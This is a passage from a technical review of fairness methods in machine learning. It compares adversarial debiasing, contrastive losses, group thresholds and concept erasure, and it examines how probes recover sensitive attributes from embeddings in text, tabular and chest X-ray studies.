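Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, report a much smaller loss. A concept bottleneck model scores an image on named concepts, such as "a stove", and then predicts from those scores alone. Their model starts from a list of 1,976 concepts and recognises 200 activities in the imSitu photographs. The adversary tries to predict gender from the model's output.

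They measure bias amplification, which is how much better one can guess gender from the model's predictions than from equally inaccurate labels. They make these labels by adding random errors to the true ones.

| | Accuracy, before → after adversary | Bias amplification, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 44.1% → 42.8% | 8.7% → 7.2% |
| Concept model with sparse weights | 41.5% → 40.1% | 8.2% → 6.9% |
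| Concept model using only the highest-scoring concepts | 43.4% → 42.7% | 7.8% → 6.3% |

According to the paper's text, accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.3 points, but the sparse model lost 1.45. The headline figure, a 28% reduction in bias amplification, compares the last model after debiasing with the ordinary network before debiasing. The adversary alone reduced bias amplification in the last model by 20%.

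Keeping only the highest-scoring concepts needed no gender labels and did almost as well as some of the adversaries. Compared with the ordinary network, it lowered bias amplification by 0.8 points and accuracy by 0.75 points. Deleting the most gendered concepts and retraining did not help. Tong and colleagues suspect that the remaining concepts took over the role of the deleted ones, which would be another case of redundant encodings.

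One experiment on text found almost no drawback. In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) trained a model to classify HateXplain posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. They added a gradient-reversal adversary to predict which group a post was about. They wanted the model's explanations to be equally good for every group, so they scored, from 0 to 1, how well the words that most influenced the model matched those that human annotators had highlighted. The gap is the difference between the scores of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring groups.

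| Adversary's weight | Accuracy | Explanation gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 76.1% | 0.048 |
| 0.3 | 76.2% | 0.037 |
| 0.5 | 76.3% | 0.030 |
| 1.0 | 75.8% | 0.024 |

The gap halved while accuracy barely changed. If the test set holds a tenth of the 20,148 posts, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1 point, so neither the small rise nor the later dip means much. The paper also gives two accuracies for the same language model without the extra training terms, 69.2% in one table and 74.8% in another, so the full method's advantage is either 7.0 or 1.5 points.

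The performance losses differ partly because the tasks need the attribute to different degrees. Sex helps to identify a voice but helps little in recognising that someone is frying food. The adversaries also affected different amounts of the model. In the speaker study, three adversaries altered the entire encoder, while Tong and colleagues applied one to a final layer and left most of the bias amplification in place. Talukdar and colleagues did not measure whether a probe could still predict the group, so their small loss may mean that the adversary removed little information about it.

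### Contrastive debiasing of language models

In *Paying Alignment Tax with Contrastive Learning*, Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025) claim that a contrastive loss can avoid the trade-off altogether. They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. The positive examples were human-written summaries and versions of them translated into another language and back. The negative examples included toxic summaries, summaries with names or numbers swapped, and text that a weaker model had generated with low confidence. They gave the contrastive loss four times the weight of the ordinary language-modelling loss.

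A classifier scored the toxicity of the new summaries, and another model scored their faithfulness to the original post. The comparison method, counterfactual data augmentation, trains the model on text with the demographic terms changed.

| | Toxicity: original → contrastive | Toxicity: gender augmentation | Faithfulness: original → contrastive | Faithfulness: gender augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
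| GPT-2 | 0.048 → 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.118 → 0.136 | 0.061 |
| Phi-2 | 0.067 → 0.053 | 0.018 | 0.044 → 0.239 | 0.035 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.083 → 0.068 | 0.021 | 0.040 → 0.325 | 0.035 |

Both measures improved in all three models, as claimed, but the improvement in toxicity was small. Scores varied so much between summaries that, for GPT-2, each model would need to produce about 4,000 independent summaries to distinguish the difference from chance. Augmentation reduced toxicity far more, though it made the summaries less faithful.

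The large gain in faithfulness may come from training on summaries rather than from the contrastive loss. The contrastive models were trained on 18,000 posts with summaries, while the original models were not. A model trained on the same summaries without the contrastive term would separate the two effects, but the main results do not include one.

Toxicity is also a poor measure of the kinds of bias that removal methods target. A summary can be polite and still describe women and men differently, and the loss never compares demographic groups. In the same experiment, using INLP to remove gender from GPT-2's representations raised toxicity from 0.048 to 0.079. The study therefore provides no evidence about whether contrastive training can hide a sensitive attribute without a tradeoff.

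### Benchmarks with simpler methods

Adversarial debiasing is one of the three most widely adopted ways to reduce bias, according to a survey cited in *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025). The other two are much simpler. Reweighting makes examples from under-represented groups count for more in training, and equalized-odds post-processing adjusts a finished model's decisions for each group. A third simple option adds the fairness gap itself to the training loss:

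L = L_task + λ · |average score in group 0 − average score in group 1|

Han, Chi and colleagues' *FFB* (2023) is the largest benchmark of training penalties, with 45,079 runs on 14 datasets. It compares direct gap penalties, two penalties on statistical dependence and two adversarial methods. HSIC, the dependence measure that FairSplit also uses, gave the best overall trade-off. *FFB* applies it to the model's predictions. HSIC did especially well on tables of personal data and less well on images.

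Of the two adversarial methods, the one whose adversary takes the predictions as input gave results that were scattered across the plot instead of forming a curve. Raising the weight did not reliably make the model fairer. The other method, LAFTR, whose adversary takes the representation as input, had the steadiest fairness during training of all the methods, so not every adversarial design is unstable.

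Han, Chi and colleagues also found that some popular datasets are too noisy for such comparisons. On German Credit, an ordinary model's parity gap by age averaged 12.2 points, with a standard deviation of 6.0 over ten runs. The largest gap in Tayebi and colleagues' five runs of an ordinary model on the same dataset was 31.3 points, so FairContrast's apparent improvement there partly reflects an unusually unfair baseline.

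*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), a more recent audit of models that predict whether students will answer questions correctly, found no useful trade-off between accuracy and fairness. It measured how differently a model ranks students in each group, using the area between the groups' ROC curves. Reweighting changed this area by at most 0.0014, less than the variation between training runs. Adversarial weights below 0.3 also had no detectable effect. At a weight of 1, one model's AUC fell by 13 points, and the apparent gain in fairness was not statistically significant.

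*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and Wong, 2025) used an evolutionary search to reweight the samples in eleven datasets. The resulting weights could give better trade-offs than equal weights or weights calculated from the data, but the size of the benefit depended strongly on the fairness measure.

### Thresholds for each group

The strongest evidence for a simple method comes from Cruz and Hardt's *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023). They trained 11,000 models, mostly on US census data with two or four racial groups, and measured the equalized-odds gap. In each setting, they chose the most accurate model regardless of fairness, then set a separate threshold for each group. The resulting curve matched or beat every other model they trained, within the margin of error.

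They identify two errors that had made thresholds look worse in earlier work. Researchers often compared a method that leaves a small gap with thresholds that leave none, although allowing a small gap can preserve a lot of accuracy. They also compared methods built on different underlying models, so a fairness method could look better just because its network was better.

To correct the second error, Cruz and Hardt "unprocess" each model. They choose new thresholds that maximise its accuracy without any fairness constraint, which shows how good its underlying scores are. Suppose a fair model is 80% accurate and reaches 82% after unprocessing, while an ordinary model is 84% accurate. The ordinary model has better scores, so it will probably still be more accurate when its thresholds are adjusted to match the fair model's fairness gap. None of the studies comparing adversarial and contrastive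 training made this check.

In 2016, Hardt and colleagues had given a theoretical reason to expect this result. If a model's scores are close to the true probabilities, setting thresholds is close to the best possible way to equalise error rates. Gradient-boosted trees probably produce such scores on large tables of data. The result may not carry over to images or text, which Cruz and Hardt did not test.

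Sakata and Fukuchi's results suggest that it does not always carry over. They compared thresholds with EPO and FairBiNN, two methods that enforce demographic parity during training. Their own method, GFB, trains a representation and then applies thresholds to it. The table gives each method's hypervolume, the area its trade-off curve covers, measured from a reference point with low accuracy and a large gap. A higher hypervolume is better.

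| | Thresholds alone | EPO | FairBiNN | GFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (images) | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| UTKFace (images) | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Adult (table) | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| COMPAS (table) | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Thresholds alone performed better than both training methods on Adult but worse than both on UTKFace and COMPAS. The COMPAS ranking is uncertain because the standard deviations on that dataset reach 0.08.

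None of these benchmarks includes a contrastive loss. Only *FFB* and the student audit include adversaries, and adversarial training did not rank first in either. Shen and colleagues' 2022 comparison tested both adversaries and contrastive losses. In it, the resampling method FairBatch narrowed the gap more than the contrastive losses and about as much as the adversaries. Someone who only wants fairer predictions has little reason to start with an adversary or a contrastive loss.

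Thresholds have two practical drawbacks. They require each person's group at the time of the decision, which a lender or employer may not know or may not be allowed to use. They also leave the representation unchanged, so they offer no protection when an organisation shares its embeddings.

### Levelling down

A fairness gap can close because the worse-served group gains or because the better-served group loses. Suppose a model detects 80% of positive cases in one group and 60% in another. Either raising the 60% to 80% or lowering the 80% to 60% would close the gap, but lowering it, which researchers call levelling down, helps neither group.

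*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow et al., 2022) found that fairness methods for image classifiers commonly reduced performance in every group, with the largest losses in the groups that had been doing best. Large networks already fit their training data well in every group, so a fairness penalty can do little to improve results for the worst-served group on that data, but it can still make the others worse.

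Zhang and colleagues' adversary similarly narrowed the false-negative gap on Adult, almost entirely by missing more high-earning men. Thresholds can have this problem too. Cruz and Hardt point out that exact equalized odds can force a model to randomise some decisions in all groups but one, which makes those groups' predictions worse than they need to be. In their example, allowing a gap of 5 points removed the need to randomise.

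A summary gap doesn't show whether the worst-served groups improved or the best-served group declined, and even detailed results can be unclear. In one of Talukdar and colleagues' tables, the explanation score for posts about women, the best-served group, fell from 0.61 to 0.60 after the full training method, but in another it rose to 0.63. The worst-served groups improved in both tables, so most of the narrowing was a real gain.

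To rule out levelling down, studies need to report each group's error rates before and after training.

### Use in production

Public accounts of these methods in real products are rare. The best known is *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (2019), by Alex Beutel and other Google researchers, about their work on a production classifier. They had studied adversarial training two years earlier, but for this system they proposed a simpler penalty on the correlation between the model's score and group membership among examples with the same true label. They report that the penalty made the product fairer on their chosen measure.

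A correlation penalty is easier to maintain because it needs no second network, but it detects only linear relationships. It also acts on the predictions, so the case study is evidence about fair decisions, not about removing an attribute from a representation.

Sakata and Fukuchi raise another practical concern, which is that a regulator may tighten its fairness standard after a company has deployed a model. A method that fixes the trade-off during training would then require the company to retrain the model. With thresholds, the company only has to search for new cut-offs, which takes far less computation for large models.

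## Tests of whether the attribute can still be recovered

An organisation that shares embeddings needs to know whether a recipient could work out people's race, sex or age from them. The usual test is to try to predict these attributes from the embeddings.

### The probing procedure

In *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text*, Coavoux, Narayan and Cohen (2018) consider a phone that turns each message into a vector and sends the vector to an online service, such as a spam filter. They train the main model and freeze it. To imitate an eavesdropper, they then run texts by writers of known age and gender through the encoder and train a new classifier to predict age and gender from the resulting vectors. They score this classifier on texts it has not seen. The eavesdropper doesn't need the original training data, since any texts whose writers' age and gender are known will do.

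On British customer reviews, the new classifier identified the author's gender 59.9% of the time, barely better than the 58.8% it would get by always naming the more common gender. On blog posts split equally between male and female authors, it scored 63.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

If a probe predicts the attribute better than chance, the representation still contains information about it. But Coavoux and colleagues warn that one attacker's failure is not enough evidence that a representation is safe.

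### Two rings of points

Suppose an encoder spreads women evenly around a circle of radius 1 and an equal number of men around a circle of radius 2, both centred on the origin. Each group's average is (0, 0), so a logistic regression trained to predict gender gives everyone a 50% probability of being a woman. Even the most accurate straight line, which just touches the inner circle, puts all the women but only a third of the men on the correct side, for an accuracy of 67%.

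The squared distance from the origin, x² + y², is 1 for every woman and 4 for every man. A probe that can compute this sum is therefore right every time, and a small neural network can learn to approximate it closely enough. An auditor who tried only the logistic regression would report no leakage.

### An adversary at chance and a probe above it

The best-known test of adversarial training is Elazar and Goldberg's *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). They trained text encoders on tweets for two tasks, predicting whether a tweet was positive or negative and whether it mentioned another user. The sensitive attributes were race (using dialect as a proxy), gender and age. Every label was split evenly, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

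In one experiment on tweets, an adversary was attached to the encoder through a gradient reversal layer. The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50% during training and stayed there, which looks like complete removal. The encoder was then frozen, and a new probe with the same architecture as the adversary was trained on the same tweets.

| Task and attribute | Probe, no adversary | Probe, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before → after |
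|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% → 72.5% |

The adversary removed 59% of the probe's advantage over guessing in the first row, but only 16% in the gender row. In the sentiment experiment, the adversary scored 49.0% on the same encoder from which the new probe recovered race 56.0% of the time. (The paper's table implies 51.0% for the adversary, which makes little difference.)

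An adversary with 50% accuracy during training can't recover the attribute with its current weights, but other weights might. A new probe trained on the frozen encoder's representations is easier to train, because the encoder can no longer change to counter it.

To check whether the probe had only picked up quirks of those tweets, Elazar and Goldberg tested the sentiment encoder on 166,000 tweets that had not been used in the adversarial training. The probe's accuracy rose to 59.7%, so the protection was weaker on new tweets than on the training tweets. The evidence for gender and age is less certain because it comes from only 436 Twitter users, with up to 1,000 tweets each. If the same users appear in the training and test tweets, a probe can beat guessing by recognising individual writing habits, which would not help it with users it had not seen.

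They also tried giving the adversary up to 8,000 hidden units, increasing the weight on its loss, and using several adversaries at once. All three changes helped somewhat, but none removed all the sensitive information, and weights above 5 made the main task impossible to learn. Restarting the adversary at intervals or giving it more layers brought no further improvement.

Elazar and Goldberg avoided the problem with the probes on the Moji tweets by training and testing their probe on balanced data, even when the encoder's training data had an 80/20 skew between sentiment and race. The probe could not use sentiment to predict race, so its score measured information about race beyond what sentiment reveals. Without an adversary, the skew in the encoder's training data raised that score from 64.5% to 73.5%.

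### Why ordinary networks keep the information

Cerrato and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect leftovers. Suppose each layer of a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant and applies a one-to-one activation function such as tanh or the sigmoid, which never gives two different inputs the same output. Their theorem states that the representation Z at every layer has as much information about the attribute A as the original input X:

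I(Z; A) = I(X; A)

If the whole network is one-to-one, different inputs always get different vectors, so in principle anyone could recover the input from its vector and learn whatever the input reveals.

Suppose one feature is +1 for women and −1 for men. A layer that multiplies it by 0.001 and applies tanh outputs about +0.001 and −0.001, but a probe that multiplies these values by 1,000 still separates the groups perfectly. A weight of exactly zero would erase the feature. The proof tacitly assumes that the weight matrices never give different people the same output in this way, so the theorem needs that extra condition. Gradient descent can make a weight very small, but it rarely makes one exactly zero.

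There are three other ways out:

- **ReLU activations.** ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so it can give different people the same vector. But when the data take only a finite number of values, the mutual information changes in jumps, and between jumps gradient descent has nothing to follow.
- **Randomness.** If the encoder adds noise, one vector can come from several people.
- **Low precision.** Rounding to a few possible values merges people who were close together. Every computer rounds a little, but usually too finely to matter.

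The theorem covers all information that exists, including information that a given probe can't find. A probe that has limited data or stops training early may miss a difference of 0.002 between groups. Experiments are needed to show whether anyone could recover the attribute in practice.

### An automated search for leaks

Cerrato and colleagues fitted models about 225,000 times, covering eight methods and six datasets, and fitted automated probes another 110,000 times. The datasets were Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, a bank's marketing records, and census data from Alaska and Hawaii. They chose the two states because automated probes predicted race there much better than linear models did, which suggested that race would be hard to remove.

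One evaluation used 15 random splits into training and test data for each method and dataset. The model was tuned for accuracy, then retrained at penalty weights from 0 to 1. The vectors from its second-to-last layer were then given to an AutoML program, which tries many kinds of classifier and settings and keeps the best, to predict the sensitive attribute. This is a much harder test than a single logistic regression, and closer to what a determined recipient of the vectors would do.

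Four methods leaked. For these, the automated probes stayed well above guessing at many or all penalty weights:

- an adversarial classifier with gradient reversal
- a method that tries to channel the attribute into one variable and then sets that variable to zero
- a method that penalises the distance between the groups' distributions
- the 2013 prototype method of Zemel and colleagues, in a widely used software library whose version has no randomness

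The other four hid the attribute once the penalty was high enough. Three of them use randomness, and the fourth is deterministic but rounds its outputs to a few values. This pattern fits the theorem, but the adversarial classifier also leaked the attribute when it used ReLU, which the theorem does not cover, so one-to-one activations cannot fully explain the leakage.

Methods often made fair decisions even when the sensitive attribute could still be recovered from their representations. On COMPAS, the adversarial classifier had the best trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity of all eight methods, yet its representation still revealed race. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that the final classifier may just be weak. If race and reoffending are correlated in the data, a model that is bad at predicting reoffending will also make predictions that differ less between races.

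### Leakage among people with the same label

A strong probe can still give false reassurance if the auditor considers only its average performance over everyone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The hospital wants to share embeddings that others can use to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), without revealing which patients have a chest tube, a sign of invasive treatment. About 88% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one.

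To remove the tube, they used LEACE, a standard method of concept erasure. It edits finished embeddings so that both groups have the same average vector, and changes the embeddings as little as possible:

r(E) = E − Σ^(1/2) · P · Σ^(−1/2) · (E − μ)

Here E is the embedding, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of all the embeddings. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, P picks out the direction in which the groups' averages differ, and Σ^(1/2) restores the original scale. Once the averages match, no linear probe trained on the same data can do better than always giving the same answer. The two rings already have the same average, so LEACE would not change them.

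Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for the diagnosis (1 for a collapsed lung, otherwise 0) and one for the tube (1 or 0). LEACE leaves only the part that is uncorrelated with the tube, which is the diagnosis minus 0.77 times the tube:

| | No tube | Tube |
|---|---|---|
| No collapsed lung | 0 | −0.77 |
| Collapsed lung | 1 | 0.23 |
| Group average | 0.11 | 0.11 |

LEACE makes the average scores of patients with and without a tube match. But among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube always score 0.77 lower. Real embeddings are noisy, so an attacker who doesn't know the diagnosis would struggle to tell a treated patient at 0.23 from a healthy one at 0, but one who knows the patient has a collapsed lung only has to tell 0.23 from 1. The edit also makes the diagnosis harder to recover, since treated patients with a collapsed lung now look almost like healthy ones.

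He and colleagues call this conditional leakage. To measure it, they gave the attacker each patient's diagnosis and scored it only on comparisons between patients with the same diagnosis. The table gives the attacker's AUC for embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. TC-LEACE is their variant of LEACE, which equalises the groups' average embeddings within each diagnosis instead of across all patients.

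| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the tube, all patients | 93.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Finding the tube, same diagnosis | 87.0% | 77.1% | 76.7% |
| Finding a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 90.7% | 73.1% | 86.5% |
| Finding a collapsed lung, neural network | 91.8% | 89.7% | 90.3% |

After LEACE, the attack scored 77.1% within each diagnosis, which shows that the embedding still revealed something about the attribute beyond the diagnosis. The release would nevertheless have passed two common audits. A linear probe on the data used for the erasure scored exactly 50%, but LEACE guarantees this result, so it is no evidence about new patients. The attack on all patients scored 80.4%, less than the 88.6% from the diagnosis alone, so an auditor could reasonably conclude that the embedding revealed nothing more than the diagnosis.

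The audit of all patients also makes TC-LEACE seem to leak more than the other method, although the two leak about equally within a diagnosis. TC-LEACE preserves the linear classifier's accuracy much better. A third method, designed for medical embeddings, increased leakage within diagnoses, raising the neural-network attacker's AUC by 7 to 14 points over the original embeddings.

He and colleagues prove that when the label and the attribute are associated, the groups' average embeddings cannot match both overall and within each label unless the embedding loses its linear information about the label. This is a linear version of the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds, and a similar result covers non-linear removal. Even an adversary that achieved perfect marginal invariance would leave conditional leakage in any representation that still helped to predict the label.

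The X-ray results come from one pair of labels, and each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. The researchers also tested 85 pairs of CelebA traits with four image models. After LEACE, a linear attacker's AUC on new photographs was 54 to 55%, while a neural network's was 86 to 90%. The main weakness of the linear audit on CelebA was therefore the rings problem, in which a linear attacker misses information that a nonlinear one can recover. Most of these traits were only weakly associated, and restricting the comparison to people with the same label changed the result by 0.3 points on average. Conditional leakage matters most when the label and attribute are closely linked.

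### What non-linear erasure costs

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents Obliviator, a method that gradually removes the non-linear traces left by linear erasure. Each round has two steps. First, a small network reduces the HSIC between the embedding and the attribute while keeping the embedding dependent on its original version and, if available, on the task labels. The method then keeps only features that still relate to the original embedding or the task but show no measured dependence on the attribute. The result goes into the next round.

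The researchers scored every method by the best of ten probe runs, three with neural networks and seven with support vector machines (a type of classifier that can draw very intricate boundaries). In one test of a simpler eraser, the neural networks scored no better than guessing, while a support vector machine reached about 80%. After the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did as well as the support vector machine. The information had been there before the reduction, but the networks had trouble learning to use it.

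Obliviator brought the probes' accuracy close to that of guessing. On fine-tuned BERT embeddings, the best earlier method on each dataset stopped 12 to 14 points short. The loss in task accuracy depended heavily on how closely the attribute was tied to the task. The table shows sentiment accuracy on tweets as the method, without using the sentiment labels, lowered the probes' accuracy at identifying race. The 80/20 row has the same skew as Moji's training tweets.

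| Skew | Before erasure | Race accuracy cut to 65% | Race accuracy cut to 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 75.4% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60/40 | 75.6% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70/30 | 74.2% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80/20 | 72.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

With no skew, hiding race lowered accuracy by less than 1 point. At 80/20, it lowered accuracy by almost 15 points, leaving the classifier not far above chance. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of how race and the embedding depend on each other. A more basic reason is that sentiment alone identifies race 80% of the time in the skewed data, so an eraser that hides race must also remove some information about sentiment.

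In the 80/20 setting, reducing the accuracy of predicting race to 65% narrowed the gap in true-positive rates from 38.2 to 9.2 points. Reducing it further to 55% improved privacy but left the gap unchanged and lowered sentiment accuracy by another 6 points, so stopping earlier would have been better if equal treatment were the only goal.

An October 2026 method reports much lower costs. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder together with a decoder that reconstructs the original embedding X from the erased one Z and the attribute A:

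L = (reconstruction error) + λ · HSIC(Z, A)

Because the decoder receives the attribute separately, the encoder has no need to store it. If Z is independent of A, then

I(X; Z) = H(X | A) − H(X | Z, A)

The first term on the right depends only on the data, and the second is the uncertainty that remains when the decoder tries to reconstruct X. Better reconstruction therefore means that the representation retains more of the other information.

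On BERT embeddings of the Bias in Bios biographies, the new method kept profession accuracy at about 74% when a probe could identify gender about 56% of the time, compared with 53.7% for always answering "man". At a similar level of leakage, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at 56% without profession labels and 61% with them. Ordinary classifiers in Shen and colleagues' experiments reached about 82% on this dataset, so the new method may lower accuracy by about 8 points, though the two studies prepared the data differently.

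These results may somewhat overstate how well the methods work. Simai and colleagues trained each model with five random seeds and reported only the one with the best trade-off, for both their method and Obliviator. Their main comparisons also use only one kind of probe, a five-layer neural network, and Obliviator's tests showed that neural networks can miss information that a support vector machine finds. The theory behind the method assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute, which is plainly untrue of gender and occupation. When the researchers gradually violated this assumption in a simulation, the attribute stayed hidden, but the method lost more and more of the information that overlapped with it.

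They also tested what happens when an attacker knows the editing method. They trained probes to detect toxic prompts from a language model's internal vectors, which the probes did with 86.8% accuracy. An earlier linear method, MiMiC, reduced this to 71.3%. But MiMiC's edit is one-to-one, and when the researchers reversed it, accuracy rose to 84.9%, which illustrates the theorem of Cerrato and colleagues. The new method compresses the vectors in a way that can't be exactly reversed, and the probes' accuracy stayed at 77.1%.

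### Contrastive methods

None of these demanding tests included a contrastive method. Cerrato and colleagues searched eight methods for leaks, none of them contrastive, and neither Akbari and colleagues nor Simai and colleagues used one for comparison. In 2022, the demographic-parity loss of Shen and colleagues leaked less than adversarial training under a neural-network probe, but that test used only one kind of probe rather than the best of many.

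Coavoux and colleagues tested an early relative of these losses against a neural-network attacker. Their "declustering" penalty is meant to push apart the vectors of two texts whose authors share private attributes. For a pair of texts with vectors r and r′, it adds

α · (0.5 − d) · ‖r − r′‖²

to the loss, where d is the share of private attributes on which the authors differ. As printed, the formula does the opposite of what they describe. For two authors with identical attributes d is 0, so the term grows with distance and training would pull them together. The sign is probably a misprint.

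There is no theoretical reason to expect contrastive encoders to do better under a harder test. Most are deterministic, like the adversarial encoders that leaked the attribute. FarconVAE is an exception because the theorem would not apply to vectors sampled from its distributions, but Oh and colleagues tested it only with linear probes.

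## Studies of medical images and of groups with different base rates

Sensitive information is hard to remove from medical data because many diseases are more common in one group than another, so features that help with a diagnosis also help predict the patient's group. Suppose half the men at a clinic have a heart condition but only 10% of the women, and a certain shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, whatever their sex. The shadow then appears in 50% of the men and 26% of the women. With equal numbers of men and women, a probe given only the presence or absence of the shadow can identify a patient's sex 62% of the time.

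In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) fitted linear probes to chest X-ray embeddings from RAD-DINO. The probes predicted sex with an AUC of 100% (after rounding), age group with 90% and race with 78%.

A model that uses this information can be accurate and still miss far more disease in one group. At the clinic, a man with the shadow has an 80% chance of being sick and a woman with it has a 31% chance. A model that predicts these probabilities and flags anyone above 50% would miss a fifth of the sick men and all of the sick women.

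### Adversaries against ordinary training

In an early study, *Risk of Training Diagnostic Algorithms on Data with Demographic Bias*, Abbasi-Sureshjani, Raumanns and colleagues (2020) reported that adversarial training gave balanced scores across groups of patients.

Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) found no such benefit in *MEDFAIR*, a much larger comparison. They trained more than 7,000 models on ten datasets of X-rays, skin photographs, eye images, and CT and MRI scans. They compared ordinary training with ten alternatives, three of them adversarial (LAFTR, LNL and conditional learning). They measured the gap in AUC between the best-served and worst-served groups, and the AUC of the worst-served group. None of the alternatives was significantly better than ordinary training, whether the test images came from the same source as the training images or a different one.

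This doesn't prove the methods have no effect, since half of the datasets contain fewer than 600 images or scans. Zong and colleagues also found that results for the worst-served group depended on how researchers chose among the trained models. Picking the model with the best overall performance, for instance, tends to favour the majority group. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) makes a similar comparison, testing adversarial training on data with deliberate age and sex imbalances.

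### Why removal cannot raise accuracy when nothing changes

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) give a theoretical explanation for these disappointing results. They divide an image into features that the disease causes (X_Z), such as a skin lesion, and features that group membership causes (X_A), such as the colour of the surrounding skin. They call a dataset unbiased if X_A does not help to predict the diagnosis Y once X_Z is known.

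Bias can arise in three ways. The disease may be more common in one group (a prevalence disparity). It may look different in one group, for example because doctors usually diagnose that group at a later stage (a presentation disparity). Or doctors may label the same condition differently in different groups (an annotation disparity).

The information that an image contains about the diagnosis has two parts:

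I(Y; X_Z, X_A) = I(Y; X_Z) + I(Y; X_A | X_Z)

Jones and colleagues argue that a representation without information about the group can use only X_Z, so it loses the last term. Removal has a purpose only if ordinary training would have used the group features, so the last term must be above zero in the training data. For removal to be harmless, the term must also be zero in the test data, which is impossible when training and test data come from the same distribution.

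The proof step that limits a fair representation to X_Z has exceptions. Suppose a shadow indicates disease in men and health in women, and the disease is equally common in both. An encoder could use the patient's sex to interpret the shadow and then output only the diagnosis, which would reveal nothing about sex. This would not reduce accuracy. The proof also assumes that representations learned through ordinary training contain no information unnecessary for the task, but probes often find such information in them. Jones and colleagues accept that removing sensitive information could help a model with too little training data.

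A weaker conclusion that avoids both problems is that, with unlimited data, restricting the encoder can't raise accuracy on data that match the training data. An unrestricted encoder could learn the fair representation if that were the most accurate one.

### When the bias is absent from the test data

To see whether removal helps when conditions change, Jones and colleagues added bias to the training data and tested on unaltered images. They used five datasets of chest X-rays, skin images and eye images, with eleven combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. In one group, they reduced the sharpness of half the images of sick patients to imitate a presentation disparity, deleted half of those patients to imitate a prevalence disparity, or labelled half of them healthy to imitate an annotation disparity. They compared ordinary training with LNL and repeated the analysis with conditional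 learning, in 660 training runs in total.

Without added bias, LNL was about as accurate as ordinary training, or less accurate, for both groups in all eleven combinations. With added bias, it clearly helped only against presentation disparities, and only when the group was easy to identify from the images. In those cases, the disadvantaged group gained accuracy and the other group lost little. When the group was hard to identify, LNL made predictions substantially worse for both groups. Jones and colleagues suggest that in these cases the sensitive features are more entangled with the signs of disease. Conditional learning showed the same trends.

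Jones and colleagues' results warrant caution because they used one set of hyperparameters for all datasets, so an adversary that suited one dataset may have been too strong for another. They also treated the original datasets as unbiased, though real medical data usually contain some bias of all three kinds.

### Imposing larger differences in base rates

Parikh and colleagues tested the conflict between the two kinds of invariance by making the groups' base rates more unequal. They used five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks from CheXpert, detecting edema (here, fluid in the lungs) and detecting cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). In the main experiment, they deleted half of the positive examples from the group with the lower base rate. In the Dutch census data, where the task is to predict whether someone has a high-level occupation, this left base rates of 20% for women and 62%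 for men.

Their main results come from fair normalizing flows, not from adversaries or contrastive losses. With these networks, one can calculate how likely each output is, so training can compare the groups' distributions directly. The table gives results for ordinary training, marginal invariance and class-conditional invariance, in that order. All are averages of three runs, and the gaps are in percentage points.

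| | AUC (%) | Demographic parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 89 / 79 / 86 | 40 / 4 / 17 | 28 / 40 / 8 |
| Dutch census | 90 / 71 / 89 | 30 / 1 / 27 | 5 / 31 / 3 |
| Communities and Crime | 85 / 67 / 85 | 43 / 5 / 40 | 20 / 28 / 28 |
| Taiwan credit | 75 / 68 / 75 | 7 / 1 / 4 | 8 / 14 / 1 |
| COMPAS | 71 / 64 / 69 | 21 / 2 / 10 | 15 / 11 / 4 |
| X-rays, edema | 84 / 83 / 83 | 15 / 1 / 5 | 10 / 5 / 2 |
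| X-rays, cardiomegaly | 85 / 84 / 84 | 13 / 1 / 4 | 9 / 5 / 1 |

The conflict is clearest in the Dutch data. Marginal invariance nearly eliminated the parity gap, but the equalized-odds gap grew sixfold and the AUC fell by 19 points. Class-conditional invariance lowered the AUC by only one point but left the parity gap almost as large as before. It also had the smallest equalized-odds gap on every dataset except Communities and Crime, where one group had fewer than 80 test examples with one of the labels.

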